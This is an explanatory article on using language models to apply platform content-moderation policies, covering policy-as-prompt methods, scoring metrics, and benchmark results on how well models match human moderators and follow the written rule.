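# Language models as content moderators: accuracy, consistency and the problem of applying written rules

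## How a language model is asked to apply a rule to a post

Content moderation is the practice of checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on the posts that break them. For most of the history of social media, human reviewers and single-purpose software shared this work. Since 2023, companies have also tried large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model receives a written rule and a post, and returns a decision on whether the post breaks the rule, often with a reason. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, noted in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is among the companies now moving towards such models for enforcement.

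A platform's policy is its written rules on what users may post, including the definitions and exceptions. Flagging a post means classifying it as breaking the policy. For many posts, this takes only reading comprehension. Others are harder to classify because the answer depends on who is speaking and why, not just on the words.

### From labelled examples to written rules

The earliest automated moderation used keyword filters, which blocked any post containing a listed word. A user could get past them by changing a letter. Machine-learning classifiers came later. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) describe in *Policy-as-Prompt* how a platform makes one. Policy staff write guidelines, and annotators use them to label large numbers of posts. Engineers then train a model on the labelled posts, adjusting its internal weights until its output tracks the annotators' labels.

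The classifier learns the rule only from the difference between the posts that annotators marked as violations and the posts they passed, and is never given the policy itself, as OpenAI explained in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). It may therefore learn almost nothing about an exception that seldom comes up in the training posts. Changing the rule means retraining the classifier, usually on new labels, and good labels take a long time to get. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes the company's workflow. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples themselves. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week, and each round of corrections adds several more weeks.

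OpenAI proposed the alternative in August 2023, in *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation*. Policy experts write a policy and label a small set of posts by hand. GPT‑4, then OpenAI's strongest model, labels the same posts from the policy text, without seeing the experts' answers. Where the labels differ, the experts ask the model for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the wording, rewrite the passage and run the test again. OpenAI estimated that this would cut the time needed to develop a policy from months to hours, but did not claim that GPT‑4 matched skilled moderators. Semafor reported in *Can ChatGPT become a content moderator* that the company had found GPT‑4 less effective than experienced moderators, though better than lightly trained ones. That comparison is now out of date because GPT‑4 has been superseded.

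Palla and colleagues at Spotify use the term policy-as-prompt for putting the text of a policy into the model's instructions, so that changing the text changes the rule without retraining. A general chatbot model can do this, but several companies now build smaller models for the purpose. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The model that Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) present in *CoPE* answers in under a fifth of a second. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, takes the policy as a yes-or-no question and returns a score. Such models could memorise familiar categories of harm and ignore the policy's wording. To prevent that, Mistral's engineers drew up sets of easily confused policies and had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one policy but not a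 similar one (*Introducing Shieldstral*, 2026).

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning about every post on a platform takes a lot of time and computing power. Internally, the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content that needs a closer look. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that older machine-learning classifiers remain the first line of moderation on almost all major platforms, while people handle edge cases, appeals and the labelling of training data. The paper also objects to treating a policy in a prompt as if it were a rule in force, because the model developer's instructions rank above the platform's. A platform can edit its policy quickly, but it still has to test how the edit changes the model's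 decisions.

### One post, from prompt to enforcement

Suppose a small forum has adopted this rule (the rule and the post are both inventions):

> Users may not post slurs. A slur is a word that insults people for their ethnicity, religion, disability, sex or sexual orientation. But a user may repeat a slur to report or condemn its use, if the post makes that purpose clear.

A user writes:

> Man at the bus stop called my sister a ——— this morning and two people laughed. If you think that's funny, unfollow me.

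The dash stands for an ethnic slur, which the user spelled out.

The forum's software first assembles the prompt, which Liu and colleagues describe as an instruction, the policy and the content joined end to end. Their sample prompt also has slots for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, any of which might help show what the user meant. The details differ between systems. According to the documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, mozilla.ai's software for running OpenAI's model makes the policy the system message, the part of the input that sets the model's job, then adds a short instruction to end the reply with VIOLATION or SAFE.

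To answer correctly, the model must check both the definition and the exception. The post contains a slur as the rule defines it, but the exception applies because the user attributes the word to someone else and rebukes the people who laughed. The correct answer is therefore SAFE. A model that checks only the definition will return VIOLATION, and the forum will then punish the user for quoting a stranger's insult.

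Philosophers of language would say that the man at the bus stop used the word and the user only mentioned it. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested how well models distinguish use from mention. They paired hateful statements with rebuttals written by human experts, many of which repeated some of the hateful wording. GPT‑4 classified about 9% (±5 points) of the rebuttals as hate speech. The researchers also ran the test on misinformation, and separately asked each model whether a text used or mentioned the offending language. Across both topics, GPT‑4 wrongly flagged 16% of the rebuttals that it had mistaken for use and 5% of those it had recognised as mention. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. GPT‑4 is an old model, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the same mechanism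 is at work in the bus-stop case.

Many systems produce a probability as well as a verdict. The forum then picks a threshold and flags every post whose probability of violation reaches it. A higher threshold means fewer wrongful flags but more missed violations. Liu and colleagues set theirs using a separate batch of labelled posts, according to which kind of error is worse. They found that when models reason before answering, the probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1, because the reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model gives it. To address this, they run the model several times on the same post and combine the results.

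A flagged post is not always removed. Large platforms often sort posts by the classifier's confidence, act automatically on some and send others to human reviewers, as Chakrabarti and colleagues describe. Our forum might delete posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.5 and 0.95 to a moderator and leave the rest alone. Some platforms also use milder measures, such as a warning label or reduced reach.

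Without the user's last sentence, the post would only report what happened, and its purpose might be unclear. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy has a similar exception. It allows users to repeat slurs to condemn or report them if their intention is clear, but Meta may remove the post if it is not. When the Oversight Board applied that policy to a post full of slurs, it noted that users need not state their intention outright. Even with this guidance, two trained moderators could disagree about the shortened post.

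The decision on a post can also change when only the rule changes. Meta forbids slurs in advertisements, even in contexts where it accepts them in ordinary posts. The bus-stop story violates a rule like that, and in a policy-as-prompt system, deleting one sentence from the prompt is enough to make the change. Karg's site *Would it stay up?* lets visitors see how decisions vary by running a statement through CoPE under 29 versions of nine platforms' rules on hate.

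Much therefore depends on how the policy is written. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, advise platforms to define every key term and to list what a category excludes before what it includes. Their sample policy has a separate category for hateful sentences inside a passage that is not hateful as a whole, and the bus-stop post would go there.

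### Platform rules and law

The forum wrote its own rule and can change it at any time. A legislature writes a criminal statute, and the courts make the final decision about what it means. On a platform, the company usually makes the final decision, though Meta has agreed to follow the Oversight Board's rulings on the individual posts the Board reviews.

The law and a platform's policy overlap only in part. Almost all platforms prohibit more than the law does, as Willner and Chakrabarti point out. For example, platforms remove spam, though a lot of it is legal. They leave up other legal posts that are offensive. Meta's policy, for instance, allows some cursing at men or women in general after a romantic break-up. A post can also be illegal without breaking the platform's policy, which is presumably why Meta offers users in the European Union a separate legal removal request for content they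 believe violates their country's hate speech laws.

The Oversight Board has accepted that Meta can restrict some speech even where criminal or civil penalties would be a concern, because such content does more harm as it accumulates. But it expects the rules to be clear enough to guide both users and reviewers, since vague rules lead to arbitrary enforcement. Whether a post breaks the policy and whether it breaks the law are therefore separate questions, and a model's good score on one is weak evidence of how well it would do on the other.

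### Scoring the decisions

To score a model, researchers compare its decisions with reference labels, which are human decisions on the same posts. Accuracy, the share of decisions that match, is badly misleading when violations are rare, as they usually are. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and found a base rate (the share of all posts that break the rule) of 2.7%.

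Take a base rate of 1%, or 10 violations in 1,000 posts. Software that never flags anything is right 990 times. Compare it with a system that flags 20 posts, 8 of them correctly:

| System | Posts flagged | Correct flags | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Flags 20 posts | 20 | 8 | 98.6% | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

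The useless system has the higher accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rule according to the reference labels, here 8 of 20. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags, here 8 of 10. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and runs from 0 to 1. It stays close to the lower of the two, so perfect precision can't make up for very low recall. For example, Majumdar and colleagues measured a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 for Bluesky's own moderation system on the random posts. Everything it flagged was a violation, but it missed nearly nine in ten violations. The ordinary average of those figures is 0.56, while the F1 is 0.22.

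The same system's precision also changes with the base rate of violations. The system in the table flags 80% of violations and about 1.2% of innocent posts. On a test set with 500 of each, it would flag 400 violations and about 6 innocent posts, for a precision of 0.99 instead of 0.40. Precision on a balanced test set therefore doesn't predict precision on a live feed. Balanced sets are common. For example, *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2024) sampled 500 removed and 500 surviving comments from each of 95 Reddit communities.

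Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, human or machine, beyond what chance would give. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Suppose two moderators each flag 5% of posts, and never the same ones. They agree on 90% of posts, but two people flagging 5% at random would agree on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If four-fifths of their flags had matched, they would have agreed on 98% of posts and kappa would be about 0.79. The two annotators who labelled each post for Majumdar and colleagues reached 0.81, and a third person settled their disagreements.

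### Precise rules and broad standards

Some of those disagreements are slips. Others come from the wording of the rule, because general words such as "incites" or "group" have doubtful cases as well as clear ones, and no drafter can foresee them all. Legal philosophers call this unavoidable vagueness open texture. A precise rule, such as "no word on this list", keeps it to a minimum. Almost everyone who applies the list will reach the same answer, and they will delete the bus-stop post. A broad standard, such as "no abusive language", can spare that post but leaves each moderator to decide what counts as abusive. Large platforms lean towards precision. Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that frontline reviewers mostly may not use discretion, so policy teams write black-and-white codes for them, which grow more exacting as the teams try to cover each new edge case. Even a rule that looks precise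 can contain a standard, as the forum's does in the words "if the post makes that purpose clear".

In October 2026, ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?*, an online workshop from a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, invited people to bring a rule they knew well and run it through several models. A model that does well on one test there may not do well on another. A keyword filter, for example, is perfectly consistent but can't recognise exceptions. A language model might agree with moderators most of the time because its training data reflected what platforms usually remove, even if the policy in the prompt had very little effect. Judging a model therefore requires separate evidence on whether it matches the decisions of people who know the rule, whether it follows the text, so that its decisions change when the rule does, and whether it decides similar cases the same way.

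## How often models match human decisions in benchmarks

A benchmark in this field is a set of posts with reference labels. In one of the first large tests, in 2023, Kumar and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT‑3.5 the description and comment rules of 95 Reddit communities, one community at a time, and asked whether it would remove comments that the volunteer moderators had either removed or left up. In the median community, GPT‑3.5 agreed with the moderators on 64% of comments. The comments it flagged were usually ones the moderators had removed (median precision 83%), but it missed about three in five of the comments they had removed (median recall 40%).

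GPT‑3.5's performance varied widely between communities. It caught 68% of the removed comments on r/movies but only 11% on r/askscience, and it also did badly on r/AskHistorians. The last two communities exist for discussion with experts, and their moderators often need outside knowledge to see what is wrong with a comment, whereas spotting an insult in a thread about a film requires none. Missing context also caused errors. For 4,131 comments that the model had got wrong, showing it the earlier comment that each one answered corrected 40% of the wrongful flags but only 6% of the misses.

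Moderators probably made some of the errors counted against the model. Two people reviewed the disputed comments on r/worldnews and agreed with the model on 48% of those it had supposedly flagged wrongly, including a plain insult that moderators had left up. The scores also depended on the model version. With the same prompts and comments, median recall was 63% for the March 2023 release of GPT‑3.5 and 40% for the June release.

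### Rare violations and live feeds

GPT‑3.5 is long obsolete, but its results in the same study show how far precision can fall between a balanced test set and a live feed. Its precision was 83% on the balanced set but 6.2% on a sample that matched moderators' actual removal rates, which averaged 2%. Kumar and colleagues drew that sample from five weeks of new comments collected after the balanced test, using the 62 communities that had enough of them.

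The base rate explains most of the fall in precision. A recall of 40% and a precision of 83% on a balanced sample imply that the model flags about 8% of innocent comments. With 20 violations among 1,000 live comments, it would catch 8 and flag around 80 innocent comments, for a precision of about 9%. Recall also dropped to 29% on the live comments, which lowers the expected precision to about 7%, close to what the researchers measured. But accuracy rose from 70% to 90%.

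The 6.2% figure is probably too pessimistic. In the live test, a comment counted as acceptable if no moderator had removed it after 24 hours, and moderators don't see every comment. Kumar and colleagues point to an earlier tool, Crossmod, which also flagged comments that Reddit moderators had left up. The moderators said they would have removed 95% of those comments.

### ModerationBench

Majumdar and colleagues avoided this problem in ModerationBench, which they published in September 2026, by labelling every post themselves, including posts on which Bluesky never acted. The benchmark has four sets of 1,000 posts, many with images:

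- random posts, of which 2.7% broke Bluesky's policy;
- posts that Bluesky had already moderated, spread evenly over nine categories such as pornography, self-harm and rudeness (83.7%);
- "near-moderated" posts, which closely resemble the moderated ones but which Bluesky had left alone (34.6%);
- posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities (none).

The paper's authors did all the annotation themselves, using Bluesky's official definitions. Although the two who labelled every post reached a kappa of 0.813, they initially disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than they finally classed as violations. Most disputes in the benchmark concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats.

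The models received Bluesky's policy in the prompt. It has about 3,000 words, compared with about 9,400 for X's, 10,600 for TikTok's and 26,300 for Meta's, so good results on Bluesky may not carry over to a platform with more rules. The table below shows the results with the full policy. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while Gemini 3.5 and GPT‑5.6 are available only through Google and OpenAI.

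| System | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | F1, random posts | F1, already moderated | F1, near-moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT‑5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0 |

The best F1 on random posts, Gemini's 0.60, is easier to judge as counts. Of 1,000 random posts, about 27 break the rules. Gemini catches about 18 of them, misses 9 and wrongly flags about 15 innocent posts. (Elsewhere the paper puts the base rate at 2.4%, which fits its recall figures better. The counts would then be 16, 8 and 13.)

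With so few violations, small differences between models mean little. Gemini 3.5 and GPT‑5.6 differ in recall by about two posts, and a standard 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall runs from roughly 0.47 to 0.82. The difference in precision is more reliable, since GPT‑5.6 wrongly flagged more than 30 posts.

Bluesky's own system is much more cautious and flagged only about three of the random posts. Software handles six of the nine categories, using an image classifier with strict thresholds. For example, it labels an image as self-harm only if the image scores at least 0.96. Human moderators handle the other three categories, rudeness, intolerance and threats, and they can't read every post. The models catch far more violations, but they also flag some posts wrongly. Majumdar and colleagues recorded 1.14 billion Bluesky posts between March and December 2025, or nearly 4 million a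 day. At that volume, Gemini's error rate would produce around 50,000 wrongful flags a day, and a platform might reasonably prefer to miss more violations.

On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, all four models have an F1 of 0.92, barely above Bluesky's own 0.91. These scores are high mostly because 83.7% of the posts are violations. A program that flagged everything would have a precision of 0.84, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.91. Bluesky gets the same score because the set contains only posts that it had flagged. Gemini's precision and recall on this set imply that it wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the innocent posts, compared with about 1.5% in the random set. The innocent posts in this set are much harder to judge, as they are the ones that Bluesky had wrongly flagged.

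The near-moderated posts are a better test of judgement. Flagging all of them would give an F1 of only 0.51, while the models score between 0.77 and 0.83. Bluesky scores zero on this set only because the researchers chose posts that it had not flagged. No model flagged any posts from verified organisations, but those are easy to classify.

### What the policy text adds

Majumdar and colleagues also tested which parts of the policy help. They divided it into short definitions of the categories (242 words), the rationale in Bluesky's community guidelines (1,574 words) and detailed rules on scope and exceptions (1,198 words). Given only the definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. The rationale helped less consistently, and most clearly in the Qwen models.

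The rules on rudeness suggest why the details matter. The definition covers crude language "without constructive purpose", but the detailed rules allow crude language when the user is exaggerating or exasperated with a situation and isn't attacking anyone. A model given only the definition has some reason to flag a post that swears about a late train.

For Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, 95–96% of decisions on random posts stayed the same whichever parts of the policy the prompt included. The remaining 4–5% is 40 to 50 posts, in a set with only about 27 violations, so those changes can make a large difference to precision.

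Prompt format can also affect the results. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven prompt templates on four open-weight models, which predicted whether Reddit moderators would approve or remove a comment. Templates that required the answer as structured data scored best on three of the four models, and the larger models were less sensitive to the choice of template.

The detailed rules in ModerationBench are partly a reconstruction, because Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow. For the automated categories, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude write policy language from the documentation of Hive, which supplies Bluesky's image classifier. For rudeness, intolerance and threats, they borrowed phrases from Bluesky's transparency report. The scores therefore measure agreement with the researchers' reading of the public policy, and Bluesky's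 own moderators might decide some of the posts differently.

### Written instructions or past decisions

A platform can show the model how it decided earlier posts instead of explaining the rules. Majumdar and colleagues liken explaining rules to civil law, which relies on written codes, and showing past decisions to common law, which relies on earlier rulings. Their example-based prompt contained the short definitions, ten posts that Bluesky had moderated in each category, and ten safe posts. They chose the examples at random, by how typical each was of its category, or by how closely it resembled the post under review.

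Typical examples worked best. With them, the top model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.59 on random posts, about the same as its 0.60 with written instructions. Gemma 4 caught more violations with examples than with instructions (recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92), but it also wrongly flagged more posts, and its F1 fell from 0.52 to 0.47. The other open-weight models also did worse with examples.

Using examples also took much more time or money, mainly because they add so many images to the prompt. Gemma 4 ran more than six times slower, and the cost of labelling the whole benchmark rose from $41 to $113 for Gemini 3.5 and from $63 to $2,001 for GPT‑5.6. Google's safety filters also blocked up to 11.4% of requests about already moderated posts when the prompt contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% when it contained written instructions.

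The examples most similar to the post under review gave the worst results. Across ten models, the share of innocent random posts wrongly flagged rose from 13.6% with typical examples to 28.7% with similar ones, and many of the extra flags were for rudeness. But Mazzoni and Failla (2026) got the opposite result in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, using a version of the same benchmark with captions in place of images. They tested Jev, a model that reads text as a language model does but returns a choice or a probability instead of writing an answer. Adding the five most similar past posts, with the decision on each, raised Jev's F1 on all four sets combined from 0.72 to 0.80. Laya, a second model of the same kind, improved less consistently.

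The selection of examples probably explains much of the difference. Majumdar and colleagues always included ten violations per category, so even an innocent post appeared with dozens of violations chosen to resemble it. Mazzoni and Failla used the five most similar posts whatever the decision had been, so the examples for an innocent post would often have been innocent too. Their examples also came from the benchmark itself, so the same people had judged both the examples and the test posts. Past decisions can evidently help, but retrieving only violations makes the model too quick to flag posts.

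### Specialised safety classifiers

Meta made Llama Guard 4 by further training a general model, Llama 4 Scout, to recognise unsafe requests to chatbots and unsafe replies, using a fixed list of harms. Llama Guard 4 scored an F1 of 0.14 on ModerationBench's random posts with its own list, and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in place of that list. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

Llama Guard seems to rely on the definition of harm from its specialised training, even when given Bluesky's definitions. It often failed to flag targeted insults and non-sexual nudity, both of which Bluesky's policy covers. It also flagged 4.5% of the posts from verified organisations, none of which were violations.

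Mistral's Shieldstral, by contrast, was designed to work with any policy, yet it scored only 0.13 on random posts, compared with 0.35 for a general Mistral model. It had a recall of 0.96 but flagged 34% of all random posts. The set-up may partly explain this. The researchers asked Shieldstral ten yes-or-no questions about each post, one per category, and flagged the post if any score reached the default threshold of 0.5. If each question independently had a false-alarm rate of 4%, the model would flag about a third of the posts that broke no rule. A threshold chosen for rare violations might have given a better result. The models also differ in size, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in Shieldstral and 24 billion in the general model.

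### When two models disagree

The general models mostly agreed with each other. On already moderated posts, where agreement was lowest, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 scored 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa that is more stable when one answer is much more common than the others. The score measures agreement on the exact category, so it counts a disagreement when one model labels an image pornographic and the other labels it suggestive, even though both flag the post.

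Majumdar and colleagues then asked the models to quote the parts of the policy that supported their decisions. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the 177 rules, Qwen3.5 never cited 47.5%, and 40.1% went uncited by both. This is limited evidence that the models ignored those rules, partly because the guidelines also cover matters such as ban evasion and attacks on the site's security, which a single post rarely reveals. The models also chose their quotations after making each decision, so a quoted rule may not be what determined it.

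The quotations are more useful for understanding disagreements. One user wrote that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma 4 classed the post as a threat and cited the ban on promoting violence. Qwen3.5 allowed it and cited the rule that permits provocative political opinions. The policy contains both rules but doesn't make clear which takes priority.

Two authors independently judged which model had made the better decision on each post where two models disagreed. They could choose either model, both or neither. Their kappa was 0.27, far below the 0.813 for the original labels. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the two authors agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time. The original kappa covers all 4,000 posts, including many easy ones, while this one covers only the disputed posts. But the benchmark still has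 a single reference label for each disputed post, which limits how much a high score can mean.

The benchmark has no labels from professional moderators, who might have agreed more often or in different cases. The authors also judged each post without the surrounding thread. This matters most for rudeness, because the same reply can be an insult or a joke between friends.

### Thousands of communities

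Reddit communities each write their own rules, whereas Bluesky's moderators apply a single policy. The unevenness that Kumar and colleagues found on Reddit with GPT‑3.5 persists in newer models. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 13,371 violations from 1,989 Reddit communities with a comment from the same discussion on which moderators took no action. The model sees all of the community's rules and must choose the one that was broken or answer that none was. Half the comments are labelled as breaking no rule, so a model that never flags anything scores 50%. OpenAI's GPT‑5.2 scored at most 57.7%.

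That makes GPT‑5.2 look almost useless, which is slightly misleading. It identified the correct rule for 43% of violations, while a model that never flags anything would identify none. If violations count double, GPT‑5.2 scores 53% and the model that never flags anything scores 33%. But GPT‑5.2 also wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the comments that broke no rule. Showing it the whole discussion, the original post and any images added less than three percentage points.

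The model did best on rules that many communities share, scoring 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion. On rules about low-effort comments, relevance and evidence, it scored between 43% and 47%, which is worse than it would have scored by never flagging anything. What counts as low effort depends on the community, and the written rule may give little guidance on it.

The scoring is strict because the benchmark accepts only one answer. In one case from the Santa Monica community, a user told another that he must work for Dell, a businessman, and then insulted Dell. The moderator had cited a rule against calling people paid shills. GPT‑5.2 picked the rule on respecting other users and cited the insult. That was a poor reason, because the insult was directed at Dell, but accusing another user of being on someone's payroll is arguably disrespectful too.

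The reference labels have other weaknesses. They come from public comments in which moderators named the rule that a user had broken, so they leave out violations that moderators removed silently, which are often the more serious ones. Software matched these comments to the community's rules, and its matches agreed with the researchers' own reading in 96 of 100 sampled cases. But the moderators wrote their comments no later than early 2023, and the rules date from November 2025, so some communities will have changed their rules in between.

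Past decisions help here as well. When Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev five similar comments from the same community, its score on PluRule's test set rose from 48% to 54%. In the six communities with the most data, it rose from 53% to 65%. One plausible reason is that earlier decisions reflect norms that the written rules leave out, and larger communities have more decisions to draw on. Past decisions also helped Jev apply Facebook's 41 hate-speech policies. Without them, it flagged 98% of the violating sentences but named the right policy for only 28% of them. With five past decisions, it named the right policy for 54%.

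In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models on moderation records from Reddit and Lemmy, a network of independently run forums, to identify which rule had been broken. The models outperformed earlier systems and worked on communities and rules that were not in their training data.

A platform could also let a model decide only the cases it is confident about and send the rest to people. On ModerationBench, Jev was at least 80% confident about 72% of posts, and 94% of those decisions were correct. On PluRule, where it had to name the exact rule, it was that confident about 41% of comments, and just over two-thirds of those decisions were correct.

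## Whether models follow the rule they are given

A model that ignores the policy and flags whatever looks harmful can still match most reference labels, since most platforms prohibit roughly the same things. It will mislabel posts where a platform's rules differ from the usual ones. For example, a forum for recovering addicts might allow frank talk about drugs.

Benchmarks that use only one policy can't reliably show whether a model is following it. Majumdar and colleagues found that most decisions stayed the same however much of Bluesky's policy the prompt contained. They reasonably treat this as reassuring, since the longer prompts only spelled out the same policy in more detail, but a model that barely used the policy would be just as stable. To find out whether a model is using the policy, researchers have to keep the post the same and change the rule so that the correct decision changes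 too.

### Deleting or redefining a rule

A simple way to test whether a model follows its rules is to delete the ones a text breaks and see whether the verdict changes. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) did this with guardrails, which are models that screen what users and chatbots write to each other. Only the broken rules were deleted from the list, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it could reason before answering. DynaGuard-8B did so only 36% of the time, although its developers had trained it specifically to apply written policies.

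Deleting the whole list had a much stronger effect. All three models almost stopped flagging, and their F1 fell below 0.06. DynaGuard evidently needs some rules in the prompt to flag a text, but the particular rules seem to matter less. The 36% figure may be slightly unfair to the models, because a remaining rule could arguably have covered the same text.

Li and colleagues also reordered the list, which should have made no difference, but DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%. Qwen3-4B gave the same verdict in 80% of cases without reasoning and in 89% with it.

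A platform can also keep a familiar label and redefine it. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) gave models expert definitions of labels, altered definitions, and definitions swapped between labels. The models often relied on what they had already learned about a label instead of the definition supplied, especially in general tasks. Explicit definitions helped more in specialised tasks. The term "hate speech" appears often in training data, so a platform that defines it unusually has reason to check whether its definition affects the model's decisions.

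The same method works for images. In one case from *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a picture of a regulated product is acceptable under a policy that allows static or educational presentation but not under one that blocks such products.

### Three rules for the same text

Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested models on three rules, giving them one rule at a time:

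- The wording rule prohibits sensitive expressions that are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant, but allows mild or incidental ones.
- The intent rule prohibits texts whose author personally expresses, endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, or pressures others into it.
- The instructions rule prohibits practical guidance for harmful behaviour, or details specific enough to imitate. It allows texts that only request, report or condemn such things.

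These rules can conflict. A user who asks a chatbot how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the intent rule but not the instructions rule, because the user is asking for a method, not providing one.

Testing each rule separately can hide a model's failure to tell the rules apart. For example, 80 of 100 texts might have the same correct label under the intent and instructions rules, and the other 20 might have different ones. A model that ignores the rules and gives each text the same label under both could be right about all 80. On each of the other 20, it would be right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its average accuracy would be 90%. Zhang and colleagues therefore count how often a model gets both labels right, separately for texts on which two rules agree and texts on which they conflict. The model in this example would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the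 second.

No existing dataset had a label for each rule, so the researchers constructed them with a method they call DECO (Diagnostic Evaluation of Content). GPT‑4.1, which was not one of the tested models, scored each text from 0 to 10 on six features without seeing the rules:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| f1 | Sensitive or offensive words |
| f2 | Themes related to harm |
| f3 | The author's support for what the text describes |
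| f4 | Steps, methods or instructions |
| f5 | Vivid, concrete detail |
| f6 | The author's distance from what the text describes, as in criticism or neutral reporting |

Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. A text breaks

- the wording rule if f1 > 2;
- the intent rule if f2 > 3, f3 > 3 and f3 − f6 > 2;
- the instructions rule if f2 > 3 and either f4 > 4 or f5 > 4.

The bus-stop post, for example, might score 4 for sensitive words, 5 for harmful themes, 0 for support, 0 for instructions, 3 for detail and 8 for distance. It would then break the wording rule and comply with the other two.

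Zhang and colleagues ran four models on four public datasets. The table shows the results for 20,000 online comments they sampled from one of these datasets, Civil Comments. The last two columns compare the intent and instructions rules.

| Model | Accuracy, intent rule | Recall, intent rule | Both labels right, rules agree | Both labels right, rules conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
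| GPT‑5.2 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 0.92 on the intent rule but caught only a quarter of the violations. The violations it missed were among the 8% of comments it misjudged, so at most about 11% of all the comments broke the rule. Never flagging anything would therefore have given an accuracy of at least 0.89.

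The models have similar scores in the last column but seem to fail in different ways. Very few of these comments contain usable instructions, so most of the conflicting comments must break only the intent rule. Gemini mostly failed to detect the intent and labelled them safe under both rules. Llama detected 62% of the intent violations but got both labels right for only 28% of the conflicting comments, so it must have failed to separate the rules and flagged many of these comments under the instructions rule as well.

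The worst results came from Toxic-Chat, a set of conversations between people and chatbots. All four models had an accuracy of at least 0.90 on the dataset's original labels, which don't distinguish between the rules. But when the intent and instructions rules conflicted, the models got both labels right in only 6% to 17% of cases. In one example, a user asked which piracy websites to avoid, and Llama flagged the question under the instructions rule.

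The models also flagged too much mild language. On Civil Comments, they caught 83% to 94% of violations of the wording rule, but their accuracy was only 57% to 63%. Elsewhere in the data, at least one model flagged a filmgoer for calling a sequel "a load of shite", even though the rule allows mild expressions.

### How far to trust the DECO labels

The study's main weakness is that GPT‑4.1's scores and the researchers' thresholds determine which answers count as correct. To check the resulting labels, five annotators with a background in language processing labelled 200 texts under each rule. Their majority label matched the study's on 82% of texts for the wording rule, 84% for the intent rule and 98% for the instructions rule.

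Pairs of annotators agreed with each other less often, on 70%, 71% and 83% of texts respectively. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the formulas, which left out "uncertain" answers. Between annotators, an "uncertain" answer usually counted as a disagreement. The annotators also had much more help than the models, which received about two sentences per rule and no examples. The annotators' guidelines included solved examples, one of which was the question about killing a person.

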